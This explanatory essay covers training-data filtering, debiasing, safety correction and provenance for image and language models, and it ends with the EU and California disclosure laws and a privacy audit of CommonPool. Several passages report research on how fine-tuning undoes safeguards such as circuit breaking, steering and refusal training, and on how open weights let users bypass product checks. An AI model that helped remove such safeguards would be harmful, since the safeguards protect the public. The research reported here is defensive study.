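The English-only models did better on ImageNet, whose pictures come mostly from a few Western countries, and worse on the international tests. One misidentified the Milad Tower in Tehran as the CN Tower in Toronto. A developer who checked only ImageNet would conclude that the English filter had improved the model.

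The household pictures came with each family's income. English-only models recognised 62.4% of the objects in the richest homes but 29.9% of those in the poorest, a gap of 32.5 percentage points. Worldwide data reduced the gap only to 27.4 points, which suggests that poor households are rare in web pictures in any language, or that their belongings look less like typical examples of the objects.

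Developers can get some of this benefit and still keep most of the accuracy on Western pictures. Pouget and colleagues trained a model on worldwide data for the first five-sixths of training and on English data for the rest. It scored 70.3% on ImageNet, almost matching English-only training, and 45.9% on landmarks, two points higher than English-only training.

The experiment tested whether models recognise places and objects, not whether they stereotype people. A model can learn to identify the Milad Tower and still link Iranians with crime. Pouget and colleagues make the same distinction, and they did not test whether training on worldwide data affects social bias.

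### Are poor filters to blame?

A supporter of filtering could reply that most of these problems come from bad filters. The remedy would be to retrain a classifier that mistakes women's faces for pornography and to replace a word list that deletes medical advice. Leu and colleagues take roughly this view, criticising current classifiers but considering filters necessary.

OpenAI's experience supports the reply. Most of the pictures its filters removed did not break its rules, so a more precise filter could have kept many of the pictures of women that were lost. But even a perfect filter would remove more pictures of some groups than of others. Suppose 80 of 1,000 pictures of women are pornographic, along with 20 of 1,000 pictures of men. Removing exactly those pictures leaves 920 of women and 980 of men, so the share showing women falls from 50% to 48%.

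This small loss is easier to defend than the loss of harmless pictures, and the reply is largely right about explicit material. Filtering removes the 8% of the women's pictures that were pornographic. Girrbach and colleagues found that the gender associations in captions closely match those in models, so removing these pictures should weaken the link between women and sex in models. Reweighting can then correct the numbers without bringing the pornography back.

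It is less convincing for filters that select by quality. People can mostly agree on whether a picture is pornographic, but there is no similar standard for which captions a model should learn from. A CLIP filter relies on what an earlier model learned from its training data. *Data Selection Through Iterative Self-Filtering for Vision-Language Settings* (2026) describes a method in which a model helps choose its own training pairs. According to the paper, such a method tends to select examples that confirm what the model has already learned, which could favour dominant views over those of minorities.

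To counter this, the researchers mix other data back in. They also suggest filtering different groups to different degrees. For example, a developer could keep the best-scoring 30% of captions in each language instead of the best 30% overall, which would leave English at 36% of the data instead of raising it to 57%. However, some lower-scoring captions would then replace higher-scoring English ones. Doing the same for gender or race would be harder because software would first have to guess the gender or race of everyone in the pictures.

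Better scoring models can help too. Pouget and colleagues used a quality filter trained on worldwide data to remove about 60% of the pairs. Models trained on the remaining worldwide data still did better than English-only models on the international tests. A filter can therefore remove more than half of a dataset without destroying its variety.

The benefit of strict CLIP filtering may also shrink as models train for longer. In *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (2025), a CLIP filter cut the ImageNet error rate from 34.7% to 31.2% for models trained on a billion examples. After 30 billion examples, it cut the rate only from 24.3% to 23.9%, and the filtered data gave worse results on CIFAR-100, another test of object recognition. A developer with a large computing budget may therefore lose little accuracy by using a looser filter.

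Checking a filter for uneven effects can be quick. OpenAI needed only a few minutes to count its chosen words in hundreds of millions of captions. But such a count would miss a change like the one in the beach example unless someone thought to count "woman" and "beach" together.

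## Is it better to remove material before training or correct the model afterwards?

In its 2022 post about DALL·E 2, OpenAI argued that teaching a model something it missed is much easier than making it forget something it has learned. Later experiments largely support this, at least for factual knowledge. But it also means other people can teach a public model what its developer left out, so filtering can make misuse harder but can't rule it out.

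Besides filtering the data, developers can correct the trained model by training it further or adjusting its internal calculations while it runs. The finished product can also include software that blocks certain requests and inspects pictures before anyone sees them.

How much protection each method gives depends on who has the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. OpenAI keeps the weights of its image generators on its own servers, so every request goes through its checks. Stability AI published the weights of Stable Diffusion, so anyone can download them and run the model without the company's checks. Corrections to the model are included in the weights, but users can undo them through further training, sometimes by accident. Filtering the training data leaves less for users to bring back, and they have to supply the missing material themselves.

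### Removing knowledge from text models

The best evidence that the effects of filtering last comes from language models. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters (weights) on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). One model learned from unfiltered text. For the others, software first removed documents on weapons-related biology, such as research on making viruses more infectious.

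The strictest filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list, which came to 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training. A milder version ran the flagged documents from the final stage through a classifier and kept those classified as harmless, which reduced the share removed at that stage from 9.4% to 5%. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

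The filtered models scored no better than chance on the harder of two tests of this knowledge, but did about as well as the unfiltered model on other subjects. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach them the missing biology with 300 million tokens of relevant text. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this text as earlier models that developers had corrected after training.

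The researchers also tested a correction called circuit breaking, which trains a finished model to scramble its processing of harmful text. The correction's effect faded quickly when they trained the model further, even on ordinary Wikipedia articles, while training on the same articles made no difference to the filtered models.

However, 300 million tokens is only about one part in 1,800 of the models' original training data, and the researchers acknowledge that this is a small amount. They expect that finding suitable text would be a bigger obstacle than the computing. The collection they used, together with related datasets and tests, cost its makers more than $200,000.

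Filtering also did not stop the models from using information they were given. When the researchers gave a filtered model a passage containing the answer, it answered well. Circuit breaking helped prevent this, so the two methods work better together than either does alone, though no combination withstood every attack.

### Why some harmful text may be worth keeping

Filtering has had less consistent results with insults and other toxic language. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) trained 28 language models, each with 1.5 billion parameters, on different versions of two text collections. They removed text that Perspective, an automated tool, scored as toxic. Removing more of it made the models produce less toxic language but also made them worse at recognising it. The models that recognised toxic language best were trained on collections without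 the text that had the lowest toxicity scores.

The strictest filter kept 61% of one collection and lowered scores on general question-answering tests by 2.7% on average. Longpre and colleagues suggest that the loss of data may be responsible, but this is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because a quality filter kept only 46% of the same collection and raised the scores by 0.7%. The quality filter also made the models produce more toxic text, possibly because books score well for quality but contain a lot of profanity and sex.

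These experiments measured what models produced before safety training, which developers now routinely add. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, tested whether toxic training data makes that later correction easier. They trained models with about a billion parameters on a fixed amount of clean web text plus text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for offensive posts. The 4chan share ranged from 0 to 25%, and about 10% worked best.

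The table shows how toxic the models' answers were on one test, from 0 to 100. "Steering" means shifting the model's internal vectors away from toxicity each time it runs. "Preference training" teaches a model to favour the better of two answers.

| Correction | Clean data only | With 10% from 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Written instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 |
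| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

The proposed explanation is geometric. A model has more concepts to represent than it has dimensions, so the directions that stand for different concepts overlap. Li and colleagues measure this overlap, or entanglement, for a concept *i* as

E(i) = the largest value of |v(i) · v(j)| for any other concept *j*

where each *v* is a vector of length 1. If the direction for toxicity has an overlap of 0.8 with the direction for medicine, moving the model one unit away from toxicity also moves it 0.8 units away from medicine. With an overlap of 0.2, the side effect is only a quarter as large. In a toy model with 12 patterns squeezed into four dimensions, a rare pattern overlapped less with the others as the researchers added more examples of it.

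The advantage is smaller than the table suggests, because strong steering also made the models worse at predicting ordinary text, especially the 4chan model. When this ability had declined by about the same amount in both models, the 4chan model scored 14.3 on a second toxicity test and the clean model scored 13.3.

The method is also poorly suited to publicly released models. Steering happens while the model runs, so anyone who downloads the weights can leave it out and use a model that scores 49.5 instead of 41.4.

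### Replacing harmful text instead of deleting it

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) looked for a compromise. They scored web text from 0 (safest) to 5 (most harmful), trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on different mixtures, and gave them all ordinary safety training. After that, every model rarely complied with harmful requests. The researchers then trained the models on school maths problems, which are unrelated to safety, and tested them again.

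| Pre-training data | Harmful requests that succeeded after the maths training |
|---|---|
| Raw web text | 38.8% |
| Only text with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
| The safest text plus rewritten versions of riskier text | 33.6% |
| The same, plus examples of refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, plus texts on ethics | 20.0% |

The rewriting kept the facts and added context. For instance, a web page showing a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, became a conversation in which a parent explains the picture to a child. When the researchers also tagged harmful passages during training and steered the finished model away from text likely to carry the tag, the success rate fell to 8.4%.

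Only the first two rows compare filtered with unfiltered data, and they differ by five percentage points. The later rows show the benefit of adding good examples, including examples of the behaviour that the test measures, but they don't show that a model needs to see the original harmful text. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) also supports adding examples. It reports that inserting machine-written documents into a language model's training data improved the model's behaviour, complemented later correction and did not obviously require filtering the rest of the data.

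O'Brien and colleagues suggest that these results differ from their own because filtering works better on precise knowledge than on tendencies. Precise knowledge, such as how to alter a virus, comes from a small number of documents, so a model trained without them doesn't learn it. A tendency, such as insulting people or going along with harmful requests, doesn't depend on particular facts, and a model can pick it up from ordinary language. They also tested filtered models from the *Safety Pretraining* project and found that they did not consistently hold up better against further training than unfiltered ones.

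### How far this applies to pictures

All of these experiments used text, so they are only a rough guide to image generators. Drawing genitals accurately probably requires something like precise knowledge, since a model cannot infer their appearance from landscapes and office portraits. This fits OpenAI's finding that its GLIDE generator produced less explicit material after training on filtered pictures, and the anatomical mistakes Stable Diffusion made with nude men, who were probably rarer in its training data than nude women.

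A generator can pick up a tendency to sexualise people from swimwear advertisements that a pornography filter correctly keeps. Filtering should therefore work better against explicit anatomy than against pictures that sexualise women or girls without nudity.

The protection may also be easier to undo than it was for biology. Text on dangerous viruses is scarce and takes experts to assemble, whereas pornography is plentiful, so someone who wants to restore what a developer removed can easily find examples.

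The results on toxic text support keeping explicit pictures in the training data for classifiers, which have to recognise pornography. A generator trained on those pictures would learn to make pornography, and its developers would have to rely on a later correction to stop it.

Rewriting works better for captions than for pictures. A developer could keep an ordinary photograph of an Indian woman and replace its sexual caption, but changing the caption of a pornographic photograph would leave the image pornographic.

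### Moving explicit inputs towards harmless ones

A developer who already has a trained model may prefer to correct it, since filtering the data would mean training again from the start. Poppi, Poppi and colleagues (2023) corrected CLIP in *Safe-CLIP*. They took harmless photographs and captions from COCO and used AI models to produce an unsafe version of each, in 20 categories that included nudity, violence and drug use. This gave them 165,000 sets, each containing a harmless picture and caption and an unsafe picture and caption.

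They then trained CLIP to treat the unsafe version like the harmless one. Suppose the caption "a couple at a picnic" has the vector (4, 3) and an explicit version has (0, 5). Their cosine similarity is 15 / 25 = 0.6. If training moves the explicit caption to (3, 4), the similarity rises to 24 / 25 = 0.96, and a search for the explicit caption is more likely to return a picture of a picnic. A separate part of the training keeps the harmless caption near (4, 3) so ordinary searches still work.

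Poppi and colleagues tested Safe-CLIP by using explicit descriptions to search a mixture of harmless and explicit pictures. With one set of real explicit pictures, the original CLIP returned an explicit picture first in 57.1% of searches, a CLIP model trained on DataComp's filtered data in 55.6%, and Safe-CLIP in 8.4%.

An explicit picture is the correct match for an explicit description, so that last figure is weaker evidence against filtering than it looks. DataComp's filters removed pornography from the training data, but nobody trained the model to avoid the correct match. The result shows that a model can still learn to recognise explicit pictures from what a filter misses, or from related material such as paintings and medical images.

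Stable Diffusion 1.4 uses CLIP to turn prompts into vectors, so the researchers could also test Safe-CLIP in this image generator. On prompts written by real users, the share of unsafe pictures fell from 35.7% to 22.2%, and on the sexual prompts among them it fell from 24.8% to 15.9%. The share fell much further on machine-written prompts like those used in training, from 26.2% to 3.6%, so the correction works best on requests that resemble its training examples.

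*Safe Latent Diffusion* (2023) describes an alternative that guides each picture away from unsafe content as the model generates it, without changing the model's weights. In the same comparison, its strongest setting reduced the share of unsafe pictures on the users' prompts to 13.5%, and adding Safe-CLIP reduced it only to 13.0%.

Safe-CLIP also made CLIP much worse at recognising ordinary things. *SafeR-CLIP* (Yousaf, Fioresi and colleagues, 2025) reports that average accuracy on 11 standard recognition tests fell from 74.3% with the original CLIP to 52.2% with Safe-CLIP.

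The SafeR-CLIP paper attributes part of this loss to poor matches between safe and unsafe captions. One training example paired "A deadly looking gun on a table next to a child" with a caption about a cake and some fruit. Moving the first caption towards the second distorts much more of its meaning than the reference to the gun. SafeR-CLIP instead searches the harmless captions for the closest match, which in this case was about a child sitting at a table with some food.

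It also changes what the model learns from each pair. Safe-CLIP's training pushed an unsafe picture away from every harmless caption in the batch except its assigned partner, even if another caption fitted just as well. SafeR-CLIP pushes it away only from its own unsafe caption, by reducing

log(1 + exp(similarity to the unsafe caption − similarity to the harmless caption))

If a picture has a similarity of 0.3 to its unsafe caption and 0.1 to the harmless one, the loss is about 0.80. If training reverses the two similarities, the loss falls to 0.60. Training starts with the pairs that are already close together and adds the harder ones later.

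SafeR-CLIP scored 60.2% on the recognition tests, eight points above Safe-CLIP but still 14 below the original CLIP. About half of that 14-point loss may have little to do with safety. When Yousaf and colleagues trained CLIP further on only the harmless pairs, its accuracy fell to 67.3%, probably because the COCO photographs are much less varied than CLIP's original training data. A larger and more varied set of examples might therefore reduce the loss. In image generation, SafeR-CLIP was about as safe as Safe-CLIP, with 16.0% of pictures unsafe compared with 16.1%.

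Gadre and colleagues filtered 16.8 billion image-caption pairs, nearly three times as many as LAION-5B contains, although Yousaf and colleagues call filtering datasets as large as LAION-5B computationally infeasible and give this as one reason to correct the model instead. Training a new model on the filtered data costs more than the filtering, but a developer building a model from scratch has to pay for training anyway.

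A corrected CLIP would also be a poor basis for a pornography filter. Many of these filters score a picture's CLIP vector, and Safe-CLIP is designed to give explicit pictures vectors like those of harmless ones. Developers would need to keep an uncorrected copy for filtering.

### Checks around a finished product

In ChatGPT Images 2.5, which OpenAI released in September 2026, a language model first checks whether a request breaks the rules. If the request goes ahead, another model checks the text and any pictures the user supplied, then the finished picture before the user sees it.

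OpenAI tested the system with prompts written to produce forbidden pictures. These are the results for sexual content:

| Model | Safe picture | Blocked | Unsafe picture shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images 2.5, main model | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% |
| Images 2.5, Flare version | 14.5% | 84.5% | 1.04% |
| Images 2.0 | 10.4% | 87.6% | 2.07% |

The newest main model appears to let through a quarter as many unsafe pictures as Images 2.0, but the difference is not statistically significant. The percentages would fit a test of 193 prompts in which one, two and four unsafe pictures got through. If the test was that small, the main model's true rate could be almost 3%.

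The system depends heavily on blocking for sexual prompts. Of these, 10.4% led to a safe picture, compared with 77% of prompts across all categories. Because the checks can stop a request before it reaches the image generator, we cannot tell from these figures what the generator would have drawn without the checks, or how much filtering its training data helped. OpenAI also gives no figure for harmless requests that the checks block by mistake.

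Blocking is most useful when the harm depends on the request. In January 2026, people used Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to make sexualised images of real people, often by altering photographs of them. A model that can edit photographs and has learned what swimwear looks like could make many such images, so they don't show that xAI trained Grok on pornography. Users supplied the victims' photographs, so filtering the training data would not have kept them out. Checking the request or the finished picture could have stopped the images.

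### What happened with Stable Diffusion

The first versions of Stable Diffusion relied on a safety checker that inspected finished pictures. The checker was not very accurate. *Safe Latent Diffusion* describes it as suitable for warning users but prone to false alarms. People running the model themselves did not have to use it.

Stability AI used LAION's own explicit-image detector to filter the training data for version 2 of Stable Diffusion, released in November 2022. Fortune (2022) reported that this filtering was why the new version had more trouble making explicit images. According to the model's description on Microsoft's cloud service, the filter only partly addressed the sexual material in LAION-5B.

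Many users were angry. A moderator of Unstable Diffusion, an online community, told The Decoder, "An artist's brush is not blocked from drawing anything". Stability AI's founder, Emad Mostaque, replied that users could themselves train the model further on explicit pictures. He also said that no critic had given a good reason to publish a model trained on both explicit images and pictures of children.

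The filter had also removed many harmless pictures. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) explains that the company loosened the filter after complaints and trained version 2 further on the larger set of pictures. Version 2.1 still left out adult content but drew bodies and hands better. It came out within weeks, which supports OpenAI's view that a model can quickly learn what an overcautious filter removed.

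But users who wanted explicit images did not need to retrain version 2, because they could keep using version 1.5, which was trained on less thoroughly filtered data. Thiel's study of LAION-5B, published more than a year after version 2, still described 1.5 as the most popular model for making explicit images. Filtering the data for version 2 could not change a model that people already had, so the filtering needed to happen before the first public release.

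### Which remedy suits which harm

Some images, such as passport scans and known abuse images, cause harm regardless of what a model produces. Removing them from the data is the only adequate remedy, because training a model not to reproduce them leaves the copies in the dataset.

A developer who plans to publish an image generator's weights should filter legal pornography out of the training data, since safeguards added later are easier to undo. A company that keeps its weights private can filter less strictly, as OpenAI did for DALL·E 3, because it can block explicit pictures that the model still generates.

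Stereotypes are harder to filter out because they often come from pictures that are individually harmless. No single photograph of a female nurse is objectionable, so a filter has nothing to remove, even if 90% of the nurses in a dataset are women. Reweighting the data, adding pictures of male nurses or correcting the finished model makes more sense. Captions that insult people can still be filtered out, with or without their pictures.

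When the harm depends on who is shown and whether they agreed, a check within the product is usually the most practical safeguard. An actor may want a picture of herself in a bikini for a film poster, while a stranger may want the same picture to humiliate her. Because the two images could be identical, neither filtering the training data nor correcting the model can allow one and prevent the other. A company that runs its own service can at least ask for proof of permission, but the publisher of an open model cannot, so the actor would have to rely on the law.

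## Can anyone tell where the training data came from?

Provenance is the record of where a picture came from and what has happened to it since. A full record would include the source, the maker, the date, the licence and the people in the picture. It would also list every change to the picture or its caption, and every dataset and model that later used either. With such records, a developer could ask photographers for permission, or find out which models were trained on a faulty batch of pictures.

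"Provenance" can mean the source of training data or the marking of AI-generated pictures. A mark shows that software made a picture, but not whose photographs the software was trained on. The EU began enforcing rules on both on 2 August 2026, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). Developers of general-purpose models must publish summaries of their training data, and AI-generated pictures must carry a label and a machine-readable mark.

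### One photograph's record

The travel blogger's photograph of fishing boats starts with a good record. Suppose her page gives her name, the date and a notice forbidding commercial use, and the picture shows a fisherman whom she could identify if someone asked. Much of this information disappears on the way to a model:

| Stage | What remains | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Web page | Photograph, caption, blogger's name, date, licence notice | The fisherman's name |
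| Common Crawl's archive | The page's code, including the notice | The photograph |
| LAION-5B's table | Image address, caption, size, automated scores | Page address, blogger's name, date, licence notice |
| Downloaded dataset | The photograph and its table entry | Any link to later corrections on the page |
| Trained model | Whatever the model learned from the photograph | Any list of the pictures it learned from |

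Someone with the image's address could search Common Crawl's old snapshots for the original page. But if a tourism site had copied the photograph, the address in the table might lead to that site instead. Hong and colleagues distinguish between the person in a picture, the copyright owner, the uploader and the website's operator, who may be four different people. An image address leads most directly to the operator.

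A dataset's licence can also be misleading. CommonPool's table has a Creative Commons licence that permits commercial use, but Hong and colleagues point out that it covers only the table and not the pictures. A company could follow the table's licence and still ignore the blogger's notice.

Outsiders can sometimes find evidence of a model's training data in its output. Hong and colleagues cite research in which Stable Diffusion and Imagen produced almost exact copies of training pictures when given the original captions. A close copy of an unusual photograph is strong evidence that the model trained on it, but failing to get a copy proves very little, because a model can learn from a picture without memorising it.

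### Links that stop working

Datasets of captioned images usually contain only links to the images, for copyright reasons, so two people who download the same dataset at different times may get different images. *Towards More Realistic Membership Inference Attacks on Large Diffusion Models* (2023) reported that about 10% of the LAION-5B links its researchers tried were dead. *Embedding Geometries of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training* (2024) reported that its researchers could download less than 90% of the images in DataComp, and that their CLIP models came close to the published results but did not match them.

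Repeated addresses can make the loss of links look larger than it is. *Probabilistic Language-Image Pre-Training* (2024) reports 1.12 billion valid links out of 1.39 billion in DataComp-1B, which suggests that 19% had failed. But the dataset also contained 148 million repeated addresses. If the researchers removed these before counting valid links, only about 10% had failed.

Some failed downloads are hard to notice because the server may send an error page, which the program then saves as an image. *Theia* (2026) describes software that guards against this when downloading Incidents1M, another dataset distributed as links. When a download fails permanently, the software tries another link from the list, until it has exactly 100,000 intact images. Two teams using this method a year apart would both report 100,000 images, but some of the images would probably differ.

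DataComp's digital fingerprints can show that a picture has changed, but they cannot bring back the original.

Changing links also make it harder to study what models learned. Membership inference estimates, from a model's behaviour, whether a particular picture was in its training set. To test such methods, researchers need pictures they know the model trained on. The 2023 study took its examples from LAION-5B, but its researchers could not guarantee that all of them had been in Stable Diffusion's training set, because website owners can edit or delete a picture at any time.

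A dataset that includes the pictures themselves avoids these problems. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) presents CommonCatalog, a collection of Creative Commons-licensed pictures that its makers can store and distribute. The contents therefore stay the same, and the licence is easier to trace. The licence comes from the copyright owner, so it does not establish whether the people in the pictures agreed.

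### How faults pass from one dataset to the next

LAION-5B and CommonPool both came from Common Crawl, and CommonPool's makers acknowledge that the two overlap substantially. When LAION withdrew LAION-5B in December 2023, people could still get many of the same links from CommonPool. Users downloaded the DataComp datasets, which include CommonPool, half a million times in October 2024. Anyone who wants a picture removed has to check both LAION-5B and CommonPool, because removing it from one does not remove it from the other.

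A dataset can also inherit faults from the model used to filter it, even if it copies none of that model's training images. LAION chose its data with CLIP, and OpenAI never published the image-caption pairs it used to train CLIP. If those pairs included few Iranian weddings, CLIP might have given low scores to accurate captions of such weddings, and LAION would have dropped those images and their captions. A model trained on LAION's data would then also have few examples of Iranian weddings.

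Suppose a filter keeps 30% of all image-caption pairs but only 20% of those showing Iranian weddings, so the weddings' share of the data falls by a third. A developer then uses a model trained on that data to filter another collection. If the model is biased and keeps 30% of all pairs but only 13% of those showing Iranian weddings, their share of that collection falls by more than half. A list of the websites the collection came from would not reveal the cause, because it would not include the data used to train the filter.

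The same goes for captions written by AI models. A complete record would have to include which model wrote each caption and the data that model was trained on.

### The Data Provenance Initiative's audits

The Data Provenance Initiative has tried to reconstruct missing records with the help of legal and AI experts. Its first audit, *The Data Provenance Initiative* (2023), traced the sources, licences and conditions of 1,858 text datasets in 44 collections. Developers use these collections for fine-tuning, the later training that teaches a language model to follow instructions. The audit found a widening gap between data that companies may use commercially and data they may not. The restricted data had more of the diverse and creative sources.

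*Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech and Video* (2024) extended the work to nearly 4,000 public datasets released between 1990 and 2024. They came from 659 organisations in 67 countries and covered 608 languages. Fewer than 33% of the datasets had restrictive licences, but over 80% of the source content in widely used datasets carried restrictions on commercial use.

A developer who checks only the dataset's licence can easily miss a restriction on the material inside it. But the two percentages can't be used to measure how often this happens, because one is a share of datasets and the other is a share of content. A few very large datasets with restrictive licences could account for part of the difference.

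The audit also found that public datasets included more languages and countries over time, but that their relative coverage had not improved significantly since 2013. For example, a collection can add ten small languages and still get most of its new material in English.

Neither audit covered datasets of captioned still images, and the method would be hard to apply to individual web pictures because the researchers examined each dataset by hand. At one minute per picture, checking LAION-5B's 5.85 billion image-caption pairs by hand would take one person about 49,000 working years.

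### Datasheets

In a datasheet, a dataset's makers explain why they created the dataset, how they collected it, what it contains and how people should use it. CommonPool's datasheet includes the warning that "it is highly likely that there is sensitive data in the dataset". This helps a researcher decide whether to download the dataset, but a patient can't use it to find out whether her hospital letter is included, because a datasheet describes the collection as a whole and not each item.

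A datasheet also does little to limit what people do with the data. Gadre and colleagues intended CommonPool for academic research but licensed its table for commercial use. Hong and colleagues found several posts on the project's GitHub page from people who said they were downloading CommonPool for a company. It is unclear whether those companies used it for research or for products.

Documentation of finished models is also patchy. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) cites an analysis of the model-sharing site Hugging Face in which only 44.2% of models had a model card, a document describing the model.

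### Disclosure laws in the EU and California

The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) calls the form for the EU's training summaries a "common minimal baseline". The six-page form covers public and private datasets, material from websites, user data, AI-generated data and the removal of illegal content.

Developers must name the websites that supplied the most data, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. They are allowed to disclose much less about licensed data, according to another firm, Slaughter and May. Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* criticises the disclosure form for accepting broad size ranges instead of the exact figures the group had proposed.

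*Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) lists the 12 topics covered by California's law, AB 2013. They include the sources or owners of the datasets, the number of data points, whether the data contains copyrighted or personal material, and when the developer collected it.

| | EU summary | California's AB 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | August 2025 for new models, with enforcement from August 2026 | January 2026 |
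| Older models | Due by August 2027 | Covered if released since January 2022 |
| Level of detail | Main websites named, sizes in broad ranges | "High-level summary", with estimates allowed for changing datasets |
| Penalty | Up to 3% of annual turnover | None in the law itself, but the state could probably use its unfair competition law |

Neither law requires a list of individual pictures. The blogger could look for her website in an EU summary, but a small blog is unlikely to be among the largest sources. If she had posted the photograph on a large platform, the summary might name the platform without showing whether the developer had copied her picture. Under the EU rules, she would have to prove that the developer had copied it, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *AI models must now set out training-data provenance*.

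The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the EU asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules. These companies included developers that had not published the training-data form or had ignored informal requests. A company that keeps ignoring formal requests can be fined.

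xAI is challenging California's AB 2013 in court. It argues that information about its datasets is a trade secret and that making it public would amount to taking its property. It also argues that the law violates its right to free speech by forcing it to describe how it builds Grok. California replies that the dataset summaries the law requires are factual product information that helps people compare systems and assess where biases might come from.

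On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continued. According to AI Law Wiki's *XAI v Bonta*, xAI had given no proof of unique datasets, specific sizes or proprietary processes that disclosure would destroy. On free speech, the judge applied intermediate scrutiny, a less demanding test than xAI wanted.

An appeals court heard the case on 18 November and had not published a decision by 28 November. At the hearing, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The appeal concerns only whether xAI should get temporary relief, but Lawfare expects the court's reasoning to influence how judges treat other AI transparency laws. Meanwhile, AB 2013 remains in force.

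### What developers have published

In January 2026, Blankvoort and colleagues searched for EU summaries and found four, plus a similar document from Microsoft. They found none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. They scored each document on up to 242 points, such as whether it gave a contact address and whether its answers were clear.

| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
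|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | A | A+ |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria | B+ | A |
| SmolLM3 | Hugging Face | B+ | B+ |
| Bielik v3 | SpeakLeash | B+ | C+ |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | D | F |

Asked whether it had trained Phi-4 on public data, Microsoft wrote that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information". Bria got high marks partly because it used only licensed data, which the form has few questions about. Outsiders cannot check a developer's answers against the data, so the grades show how well the developer filled in the form, not whether its answers are true.

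Many more summaries had appeared by the time enforcement began. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) counted 39 in early August and estimated that another 20 models should have had one. The later summaries include those for the image generators FLUX 3, GPT Images 2.0 and Midjourney.

The California disclosures tend to be vaguer. PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) found that OpenAI and Anthropic described their data in general terms, without detailing specific datasets. OpenAI groups the data for all its systems together and says collection began around 2018. xAI also names only broad groups, such as public internet data and third-party material. An illustrator could not tell from either disclosure whether the company had trained a model on one of her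 drawings.

### Open and closed datasets

Researchers can search public datasets, which exposes their makers to criticism that a company with a secret dataset can avoid. LAION withdrew LAION-5B after Thiel found illegal images through its published links. Amazon's confirmed cases show that private collections contain such images too, but outsiders learned of those cases only because Amazon reported them.

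Even a court can struggle to find out what a closed dataset contains. Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful* describes a copyright case in which Meta identified only nine magazine issues, spanning 17 years, that it had used for training. The judge said the idea that there were only nine "seems rather fanciful to me".

Companies have a commercial reason for secrecy. xAI says that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what data to collect. Gadre and colleagues' filtering experiments showed that the choice of data is valuable. But its value is a stronger reason to keep the exact selection method secret than to refuse to say which public datasets went into a model.

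Disclosure could also lead to lawsuits. The Law Society of Ireland warns that EU summaries may create legal risks in the United States, where courts have not settled whether training on copyrighted work is fair use. It also warns that some developers may decide not to launch in the EU. The legal risk explains why companies want secrecy, but it is a poor reason for the public to accept secrecy, because a photographer with a valid claim needs the information the company would rather withhold.

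Developers have safety reasons for keeping some records private. A public table can lead people to illegal images or private documents, which is why LAION removed millions of harmless links along with the illegal ones. CommonPool's table gives the position of each detected face so that software can blur it, but Hong and colleagues note that anyone can use the same positions to extract the faces. They also warn that a search tool meant to help people find their own pictures could help someone else gather information about them. These risks are good reasons to restrict access to individual records, but not to hide a dataset's main sources or how its developer filtered it.

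Developers could let auditors examine the full records under controlled conditions. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) reports that the AI Office can already demand documents and run its own evaluations. It also reports a Hungarian proposal to put EU safety teams inside leading AI companies. A more limited check could resemble LAION's comparison of fingerprints with child-protection organisations. An auditor could use perceptual hashes to check whether the blogger's photograph is in a private dataset.

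Martino Lena considers access necessary but not enough, because companies make many of the decisions behind their safety claims themselves and do not have to disclose that they were choices. For example, an auditor who learns that a filter removed 2% of a dataset also needs to know how the company defined "unsafe" and what threshold it chose. She proposes a public list of the kinds of decision that companies should explain.

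Auditors also cannot recover information that a developer never collected. If a company trained a model on pictures from LAION-5B, an auditor with full access might find the blogger's photograph, its caption and its old address, but would not find her licence notice, the fisherman's name or any record of whether either of them had agreed.

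## May people's pictures be collected without their consent?

A developer who knows where every picture came from must still decide whether to use the pictures. People usually defend scraping by saying that the pictures were already public. Hong and colleagues examined what "already public" covers in CommonPool, the 12.8 billion image-caption pairs behind the DataComp competition.

### What the CommonPool audit found

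In April 2025 the researchers downloaded the links and captions of a random 12.8 million pairs, 0.1% of the dataset, and every picture in that sample that was still online. They used one program to extract any text in the pictures and another, Microsoft's Presidio, to search that text and the captions for names, card numbers and other personal details. Presidio often flagged random digits as account numbers, so the researchers inspected the results and counted only what they could confirm.

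They confirmed credit cards with the holder's name and security code, US driving licences, social security numbers, and passports from various countries. Most of the birth certificates belonged to celebrities. Another 142 pairs gave someone's full name along with their religion, race, ethnicity or sexual orientation. In one of these, a high-school student had given a news site a photograph from a queer event to accompany an interview. The researchers disguised this example before describing it.

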